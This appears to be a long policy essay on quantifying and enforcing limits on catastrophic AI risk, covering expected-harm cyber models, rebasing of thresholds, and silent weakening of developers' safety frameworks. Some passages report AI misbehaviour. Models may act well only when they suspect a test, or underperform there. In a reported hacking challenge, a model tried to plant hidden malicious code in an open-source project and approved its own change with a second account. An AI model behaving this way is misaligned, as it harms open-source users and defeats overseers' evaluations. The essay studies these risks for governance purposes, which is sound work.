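Outsiders cannot repeat the assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR shared its main conclusions freely. Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and the forecasts for future models. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable worry if the information describes how to make AI research faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended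 on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

Those forecasts became important within a week, when Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Counting expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But the filing, as Zinner notes, does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration, so nobody outside the company can check how far from the baseline Anthropic expects to be.

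## Estimating total risk well enough to enforce a limit

A relative test needs only a comparison, but a ceiling or a cumulative budget needs an estimate of total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so analysts build the total from parts that they can count or judge. They usually measure expected harm, which is the number of attempts in a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm from each success. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues limit the rate of progress instead of calculating expected harm, but for cyberattacks they do the full calculation and publish every number in it.

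### Ten kinds of cyberattack

The calculation starts with the harm that would happen without AI. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take the figure from another team's review of 27 earlier estimates. It includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

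They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, or kinds of attack. Each pathway has a yearly number of attempts N, a success rate P and a loss per success h:

expected harm = N × P × h

For password phishing, 80 million attempts that succeed 10% of the time and cost $10,000 each come to $80 billion.

AI enters as extra attempts. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview that anyone can use over the internet, Anterola and colleagues assume a percentage of additional attempts on each pathway and a success rate for those attempts. Six of the ten pathways are:

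| Pathway | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of the extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
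| Attacks through a software supplier | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| Attacks on a whole country's systems | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

All ten add up to $67.9 billion a year. Finally, Anterola and colleagues adjust this for release conditions, because a model that only vetted customers can use does less harm than one that anybody can download. They multiply each pathway by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights. For vetted customers it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, since a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

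| Release condition | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
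| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. At the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and the model's total covers a year of mostly small crimes.

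### How firm the numbers are

Anterola and colleagues call their parameters illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. They chose the ten baseline rows to sum to $500 billion, and they set the exposure factors by their own judgement, without a source.

The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies is one of the few inputs based on a test. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries. With only ten tries, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%, about seven times lower. They don't resolve the difference. Using the lower rate would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because cheap, common crimes make up nearly three quarters of it.

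Two omissions matter more, and they affect the total in opposite directions. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so it leaves out any improvement by criminals who were already phishing. If their success rates rose as much as is assumed for newcomers in the table, the total would be about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing for defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from the cheap crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

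Public access is still over the line, since even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. The conclusion that vetted access is under the line is much weaker. With the highest baseline, vetted access comes within a factor of two of the line, so it would go over if an auditor found that the exposure factors were twice as high as assumed.

### From expected harm to the chance of a catastrophe

The invented board's ceiling limits the chance of a catastrophe to 0.30% a year. That chance has to be calculated from the individual rows of the table above, because the expected-harm total does not show it. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year to disrupt critical infrastructure, and 0.2% of them succeed, which gives a 0.24% yearly chance of a $3 billion incident. The bottom row adds another 0.02 percentage points. Public release would therefore carry about a 0.26% yearly chance of an incident above $1 billion,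 just under the ceiling.

Those two rows contribute less than $10 million to a total expected harm of $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues kept the success rates on the hardest pathways small but above zero, and note that setting them to zero would not change the headline total. Doubling them would not change it either, but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 0.53%, well over the ceiling. A supplier attack costs $500 million on average, so some would cost more than $1 billion. If one in ten did, the yearly chance of catastrophe would rise by about 3.5 percentage points.

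How much a safeguard helps also depends on which measure is used. Limiting the AI model to vetted customers cuts expected harm more than 200-fold, because it shuts out the many petty criminals. It cuts the chance of an attack in the bottom two rows only about 11-fold, because those attackers are the most likely to pass vetting. A board that used a risk model built for total losses to enforce a limit on catastrophe would overrate this safeguard.

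The catastrophic rows are probably also the least accurate. The baseline, which assumes no AI, implies about seven successful attacks a year that each cost $3 billion or more. Attacks that large make headlines, so an analyst could check this figure against the public record and would probably find it too high.

### Adding risks that depend on each other

Expected harms can be added even when the pathways are connected, as long as each loss is counted only once. The ten pathways don't always meet this condition, because stolen passwords often lead to ransomware and part of the same loss may appear in two rows. Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the rows with an attack tree, which follows each chain of events to its end and counts the harm there.

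Correlation between the skills needed for each stage of an attack matters more as the number of stages grows. Suppose an attack has two stages and one attacker in ten can get through each. If the skills were unrelated, one attacker in 100 would complete both stages, but if the same people had both skills, one in ten would. An analyst who multiplies average success rates without asking who is attempting the attack can therefore underestimate the chance of success by a factor of ten with only two stages.

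Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They suggest tools from other industries, including Bayesian networks and copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the chance of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A copula is a formula that joins separate probability estimates and specifies how strongly they move together. Either could represent the attacker with both skills, but someone still has to estimate how strong the connection is.

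Harms of different kinds also need a common unit to be added together. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. American transport regulators routinely convert deaths into dollars, but Anterola and colleagues leave that conversion out of their biological model because people would dispute it. A board can avoid the conversion by limiting the chance of an incident that meets a single legal definition, such as California's, which covers both deaths and damage. It can then add the chances from different dangers.

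### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm.

Breach reports and insurance claims record how often cyberattackers succeed, so they can show that an estimate is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the observed rate is effectively zero. Experts therefore have to judge how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed at a stage that no such attacker has attempted. Better methods can make these judgements more careful, but there are almost no outcomes to check them against.

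The structure of the chain is also in dispute. If every stage is necessary, one hard stage protects against the whole attack, and AI that helps only with planning adds little risk. But some stages can be completed in several ways, and treating such a stage as a single obstacle understates the attack's chance of success. Laboratory automation may also be making the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the reassurance from hard stages as temporary and as something evaluators should keep checking.

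They specify the limit they would set if the estimates existed. Experts would give a range for how much a model helps at each stage. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges, and the limit would apply to the 90th percentile of the results. The improvement would have to come at the hard stages, because models already do very well on tests of the easy ones.

### What a tenfold error does to a limit

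Suppose the invented board's estimates may be ten times too high or too low. At 10% a quarter, the risk takes about 24 releases, or six years, to grow tenfold. The error in a single estimate could therefore be as large as six years of growth in risk.

How the board treats that margin decides when the 0.30% ceiling takes effect:

| When the board refuses a release | Highest estimate it approves | First release it refuses |
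|---|---|---|
| If the true risk could be above 0.30% | 0.03% | Release 1 |
| If the best estimate is above 0.30% | 0.30% | Release 12 |
| Only if the true risk must be above 0.30% | 3.0% | Release 36 |

The strictest reading rules out even the developer's first release, because the true risk behind its estimate of 0.10% could be 1%, while the loosest allows releases to continue for almost nine years. A policy that sets a ceiling without specifying how to treat uncertainty therefore leaves most of the decision open.

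A flawed assumption tends to repeat in every estimate, so the errors do not average out. If the true risk is always ten times the estimate, the estimates still rise by 10% a quarter, and the board sees the right trend but the wrong level. It refuses release 12 on schedule, but the true yearly chance at that release would be 3.1%. A budget has the same weakness. If the ledger shows 0.90% of cumulative hazard after sixteen quarters, the true figure could be 9%.

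When errors vary from one estimate to the next, a developer may be able to get under the ceiling by commissioning several estimates and submitting the lowest. Suppose the ceiling is 0.30%, the true risk is 0.60%, and 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 28% of estimates come out below the ceiling. A developer that submitted the lowest of three independent estimates would pass 62% of the time. The board should therefore choose the estimator itself and keep every result.

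A change of method can also make room under the limit. If a new assumption halves the estimate, seven more releases fit even though the models haven't changed. The assumption may well be right, but the board should apply it to all the earlier models too, and be wary of revisions that arrive just as a release is due.

Much smaller errors cause problems near a limit, as in the dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit the same evidence, but "less than two" sounds as if Anthropic had stayed under the limit.

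### How Anthropic states its total

Developers who publish a judgement about total risk do so in words. The fullest example is Anthropic's 186-page risk report of 14 August 2026, which assesses the company's models up to 15 July together instead of one release at a time. It includes an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Assessing all models together is an advance for an approval rule, because the developer cannot then hide growth in risk that separate assessments would miss.

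*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three dangers in the report: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the argument about misalignment has a formal model behind it. Anthropic rates the dangers separately:

| Danger | Rating in August 2026 | Change since February |
|---|---|---|
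| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from very low |
| Automated research | Low | Less confidence in the rating |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | No higher than low | Up, after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards |

Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support a misalignment rating of "very low", according to a Benzinga story republished by Webull. It chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests. Raising a rating to allow for uncertainty is sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the word "low" alone whether the risk went up or the company's confidence went down, and a board would respond differently in the two cases.

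Verbal ratings also hide slow growth in risk. The accounts of Anthropic's ratings don't give probabilities, but suppose "low" meant a yearly chance between 0.10% and 1%. The hypothetical developer would start at the bottom of that range and could make 24 releases without a change of rating. Verbal ratings also can't be added, so three ratings of "low" don't show whether the total risk is still low.

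The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had a gap from May 2025 until April 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and changed its weapons rating retroactively. Any estimate that assumed the filters were working everywhere was too low for those eleven months. Under a cumulative budget, the board would have to add the extra risk from that period to the developer's total after the fact.

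### Arguing from earlier models

Anthropic now argues that a model's overall risk is acceptable, instead of asking whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company explains that it had promised such reports for future models beyond Opus 4.5 to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". It called the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

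Such an argument can draw on experience with earlier models, since millions of people have used them and any common failure would have shown up. But that experience is weak evidence about catastrophes. Three years without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 63%. Showing from experience alone that the chance is below 0.30% would take about a thousand years without a catastrophe.

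Experience can inform the estimate only indirectly, through smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Relying on experience also brings back the moving baseline. If a developer argues that the last model did no great harm and the new one is only a little more capable, it is using the previous model as the baseline, and each new rating builds on the last. A developer can avoid this by periodically estimating the new model's risk from scratch.

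METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote of the February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." By November, after an assessment with much wider access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

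Other reviews were narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR (2026) received an unredacted text of the sabotage report in February and a revised one in March, and reviewed both.

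People who describe a risk with the same word may also disagree about its size. A company that privately estimates a risk at 0.05% a year and a reviewer who estimates it at 0.5% might both call it low, but under the invented board's ceiling the company would approve the model and the reviewer would refuse it.

### Models that suspect a test

The evidence for these ratings comes largely from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers' own system cards describe growing awareness of being tested among recent frontier models.

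Suppose evaluators put a model through 1,000 tempting situations and it behaves well in all of them. If those situations are typical, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the model would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the situations, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in such cases is then 7.2%, about 24 times as high.

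That is the worst case. A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would anywhere else, and its good behaviour is some evidence of safety if it is equally suspicious in real use. But nobody can assume this, and assuming it wrongly would understate the risk, since a model that would behave badly in real use has more reason to behave well in a test. Test awareness can also make a model look less capable than it is, which would lower the success rates used in an expected-harm model.

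Capability tests have limits even without suspicion. The success rate on the simulated network attack depends on how much computing a model may use, and a tenfold increase improved results by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues list a model that fails all ten tries as succeeding less than 5% of the time, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would also fail all ten about one time in 18. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

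### The case for estimating anyway

Touzet and colleagues argue that ability scores can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace it, because they leave out who would misuse a model, against whom, and how that would cause harm. A company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the model, so it makes the same judgement without writing it down. When the assumptions are written down, an outsider can dispute any one of them, as anyone can with the bottom rows of the cyber table.

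A rough estimate is also enough when a model is far from the limit. A model estimated at 68 times a limit would still exceed it if the estimate were ten times too high. A rough estimate is inadequate only near the limit, where the board can ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards before it decides.

Structured expert elicitation is the main way to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Typically, experts give private estimates with ranges, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Touzet and colleagues recommend checking how well the experts are calibrated, for instance by asking them questions with known answers. In the study that supplied the stage-by-stage cyber figures, a panel of human experts covered only one of nine scenarios. Multiplying estimates across many stages also magnifies any bias the experts share. If they overstate the chance of success at each of seven stages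 by a factor of 1.25, the product is about 4.8 times the correct value.

**Using bounds.** A board can apply the ceiling to the top of the range instead of the middle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anterola and colleagues instead use the lower bound: they want stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate in the network attack is above zero. With the standard formula, a single success is enough to meet that condition. A model with a 5% success rate would trigger the rule 40% of the time in 10 tries and 92% of the time in 50. Because developers could avoid triggering it by running fewer tries, it is essential to fix the number in advance, as Anterola and colleagues propose. A rule based on the upper bound would reward developers for running more tries.

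A board that wants to keep risk below 0.30% needs a margin for error. If estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, it must hold the estimate to 0.03%. If they are wrong by at most a factor of three, it could allow 0.10%, and the invented developer could at least release a model no riskier than its starting point. A margin that shrinks as the evidence improves gives developers a reason to gather better evidence. Without a margin, a developer gains from vague estimates whenever the middle of the range looks acceptable.

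**Fixed requirements.** Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimates. A board could likewise require certain safeguards for any model that completes the simulated network attack. A proof that a component cannot fail in a given way would be a stronger guarantee, but such proofs are mostly unavailable for AI because developers train their models instead of designing them part by part.

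### Updating the estimate while a model is in use

A risk estimate goes out of date as people find new uses for a model. *CENTRY* proposes software that revises the estimate continuously. The software predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the difference to update its estimates of how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model. It then restricts whichever part appears too risky. The software never directly observes the total risk, which is defined as expected harm.

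The paper proves that the system would stay within a risk budget, but only under the assumptions it states for each result. It gives an illustrative example but no field test. It acknowledges that dividing the risk among three components is a convenience, because the components interact and their effects may be impossible to separate.

Ordinary use reveals little about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that a model's yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. If the board also knew that serious near misses happen 100 times as often as catastrophes, two years without a near miss would lower it from 50% to 14%. Continual updating therefore requires records of near misses and a believable estimate of how often they occur relative to catastrophes. Anterola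 and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by California and the EU will supply some of this data. But a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm would produce no near misses.

SaferAI collected the remaining questions in September 2026 in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts and later analysis, the paper sets out an agenda covering the structure and scope of risk models, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to validate the results, and who should govern them. It also compares two leading approaches, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario, like the cyber model, and another that uses Bayesian networks to set thresholds. Validation is the hardest item for a board that wants to enforce a limit, because nobody can test a model of catastrophe against events, and trust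 in it can only come from checking its parts.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that progress also depends on independent evaluation, on disclosure that gives different audiences different levels of detail, and on institutions that can maintain a risk model for years. A ten-year budget with quarterly releases would need about forty estimates made by the same method, or converted to it, even as the staff, tests and models change.

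## Changing the limits, and acting when they are reached

A ten-year budget will outlast its original tests and staff, and probably some of its assumptions, so its authors need a way to change it. Rebasing, which means replacing a frozen baseline or ceiling with a new one, can bring back risk creep. Suppose the invented board freezes its baseline at 0.10%, allows a 50% increase, and rebases every year to the level the developer has reached. Each year's four releases raise the risk by 46%, which is within the tolerance. All twenty releases over five years pass, and the yearly chance ends at 0.67%, as it did under a moving baseline.

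### What a rebasing rule needs

Correcting a number is different from loosening a limit. Suppose the board learns that its method has been giving half the true figure for every model. The frozen baseline should move to 0.20%, the developer's true starting point, and its limit should move from 0.15% to 0.30%, because doubling every model's figure leaves the comparison between them unchanged. The ceiling should stay at 0.30%, because a better estimate doesn't change how much risk people will accept. Release 11 therefore goes from 0.285% to 0.57%, far over the ceiling. If the board doubled the ceiling as well, it would accept twice as much risk as it had agreed to.

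The people who want a release approved should not be able to move the limit it must meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board of directors approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. This separates the two decisions, but both are still made inside the company. A stricter rule would let a developer tighten its limit at once but require an outsider's consent to loosen it.

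The rule can list in advance the acceptable reasons for changing a limit, such as a corrected measurement or a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Being unable to meet the limit should not be on the list. Anthropic has a similar principle for its published safety goals, which it will "strive to avoid" lowering simply because it cannot achieve them, but this principle does not extend to its capability thresholds.

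Existing duties to disclose changes to the limits mostly apply after the change is made. California's SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and a justification. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Anthropic publishes changes on or before the day they take effect, so there may be no advance notice. If the board in the invented example required two quarters' notice, it could not raise the ceiling to let release 12 through when that release came up for approval. Releases 12 and 13 would both face the old limit.

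When the board changes a limit, it should report each result against both the old and new limits for a stated period. Suppose it raises the ceiling from 0.30% to 0.40%. Release 12, at 0.314%, is below the new ceiling, above the old one and 3.1 times the original baseline. Later rebasing can't change that last figure, but someone has to keep reporting it.

Anthropic has done part of this. ConductAtlas, a site that records provisions in AI companies' documents, quotes the Claude Opus 4.8 system card on a change to a chemical and biological threshold. Anthropic called the change a clarification and believed its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. To detect a loosening, though, readers need to know whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold.

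Repeated rebasing needs its own limit. Three increases of a third each would take the ceiling from 0.30% to 0.71%, and the board might have a respectable reason for each one. This is Quinn's puzzle again, except that the ceiling rises gradually instead of the risk. The board can prevent this by capping the sum of all loosening, for example at 0.40%, unless a public authority agrees to more.

### How developers have moved their limits

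Many of the examples come from Anthropic because it publishes the fullest record. It has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In the same review, it found that its tests in one domain were not designed to show the required sixfold buffer between a model and the danger level, and its new policy dropped the sixfold figure. Both explanations are plausible, and the company volunteered the lapses, but in both cases it missed a requirement and then relaxed it.

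Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's stronger set of protections, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. That may well be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, with Claude Opus 4, and a reviewer should ask why it reached this view just before then.

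The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

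Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, are more sympathetic. They report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. The argument about incentives applies to any ceiling with a severe penalty. One remedy is to soften the penalty, as Anthropic did. Another is to leave the limit in place and have someone other than the developer make the estimate.

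Google's case is smaller but more relevant to frozen baselines. Its threshold for automated AI research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later text refers only to "historical rates", and Google's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". If progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024 and at twice that pace in 2025 and 2026, the 2026 pace would be twice the old baseline but only about 1.6 times the average of all seven years. That second ratio would keep shrinking as more years at the faster pace entered the average.

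### Changes that developers do not announce

Google's lost date comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how much of each change a reader could learn from the developer's own account. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with their changelogs and announcements. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting any statement that binds the developer to a practice, with any strength from "must" to "may".

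Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some changes were announced and others went unmentioned. Others were partly disclosed, with the account naming the type of commitment but not saying how it had changed.

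| Revision | Material changes | Not properly identified | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
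| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The third column includes the changes in the fourth. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For example, OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The second version keeps this only as a discretionary clause, and none of the twelve changelog items mentions the change.

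The 75% excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If these count as strengthenings, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. The figures also give a trivial change the same weight as the loss of a threshold. A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, other runs and models checked it, and Zhu, the only person involved in the coding, settled the disputes. The checkers agreed well on which changes were material but poorly on the line between "announced" and "partly announced", so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%.

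Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and can overlook changes to individual commitments. That would explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings go unannounced more often.

A list of every change helps readers see what a revision altered. Anthropic publishes some revisions with a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Its redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes among 61 commitments, while its written notices missed two. It published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu proposes legally requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. The rate of poorly identified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and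 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

Outsiders also need the old versions of a rule to check how it has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same address or version label, and two of the replacements made material changes. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has an itemised changelog for four versions, but nobody can check it because the company has withdrawn the first three. The archive for a frozen baseline should therefore include every version of the rule itself.

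### The danger that Anthropic stopped listing

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also removed its references to cyberattacks. The policy had never set a formal threshold for cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy listed them as a capability under "active assessment", although *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included them among the dangers the policy covered.

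The new policy gave no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to doubt that cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe. A footnote in version 3.4 is consistent with this. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions such as California's to separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

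In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip hidden malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic had no cyber rating, so it raised its misalignment rating instead, mainly because of these results.

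Leaving a danger out of the total has the same effect as raising the ceiling. Suppose the invented developer's total is 0.28%, of which 0.10% comes from cyberattacks. If the board drops that category, the total falls to 0.18%, and five more releases fit under the 0.30% ceiling. A rebasing rule should therefore treat removing a category as loosening the limit. If the category doesn't belong, the board can remove its share of the ceiling as well.

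### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Some developers reserve the right to loosen their limits when a competitor is less careful. Williams and colleagues compared these clauses in October 2025. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Google could lower its security level for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. OpenAI set the most conditions. Before loosening its safeguards, it had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also had to stay more protective than the rival and share information to show this.

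Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that the extra risk attributable to it would be small, and OpenAI that a careless rival limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitive, but argue that a developer would have to establish three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic was still unsure about Claude Opus 4 when it released it with ASL-3 protections. A rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated.
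2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, and others, such as those applied before release, do not show in a model's behaviour. Different methods can also give the same protection.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. This requires a definition of "meaningfully" and an estimate of the total.

If its errors were independent, a developer that was 80% likely to be right on each point would be right on all three only about half the time. The errors are probably also biased in one direction, since a company under commercial pressure tends to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

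The third point also depends on the type of danger. For misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. For loss of control, a second risky model could double the chance, or more than double it if the two systems interacted.

Standards can then erode suddenly. Suppose four developers each carry a yearly risk of 0.10%, and one abandons its safeguards, so its risk rises to 0.30%. If the others keep their safeguards, the total is 0.60%. If they match its higher risk, the total is 1.20%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would not help much, because the total would still be 1.17% if the other three developers each went to 0.29%.

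Standards can also erode gradually, even if no one defects. If each of the four loosens its safeguards slightly every quarter, raising its risk by 5% each time, each can truthfully call its own step small, but the total risk grows from 0.40% to 1.06% in five years. An outsider would see the sudden collapse and might intervene, but could easily miss the slow one. A company that uses such a clause may also face legal trouble, because its earlier safeguards make it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

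Anthropic's clause is no longer in force. Under version 3.4, if the company decides to proceed largely because other developers impose similar risks anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare rivals' models and safeguards and describe what the company did to seek regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is an improvement because readers learn about the total risk, but it does not cap that risk.

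Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. It used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and promises more in some situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it will match them.

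OpenAI's clause comes from the second version of its framework, the latest in Zhu's collection, but the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google has revised its framework since Williams and colleagues quoted it, so the quoted clause needs checking against version 3.1. Meta and Microsoft, whose baselines include other developers' models, have also issued new versions of their frameworks, but Amazon, which has a similar baseline, has not.

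### What to do when the limit is reached

The obvious response when a risk budget is used up is to stop releasing models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in December 2025 that nine of twelve developers had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Both counts included Anthropic's old policy.

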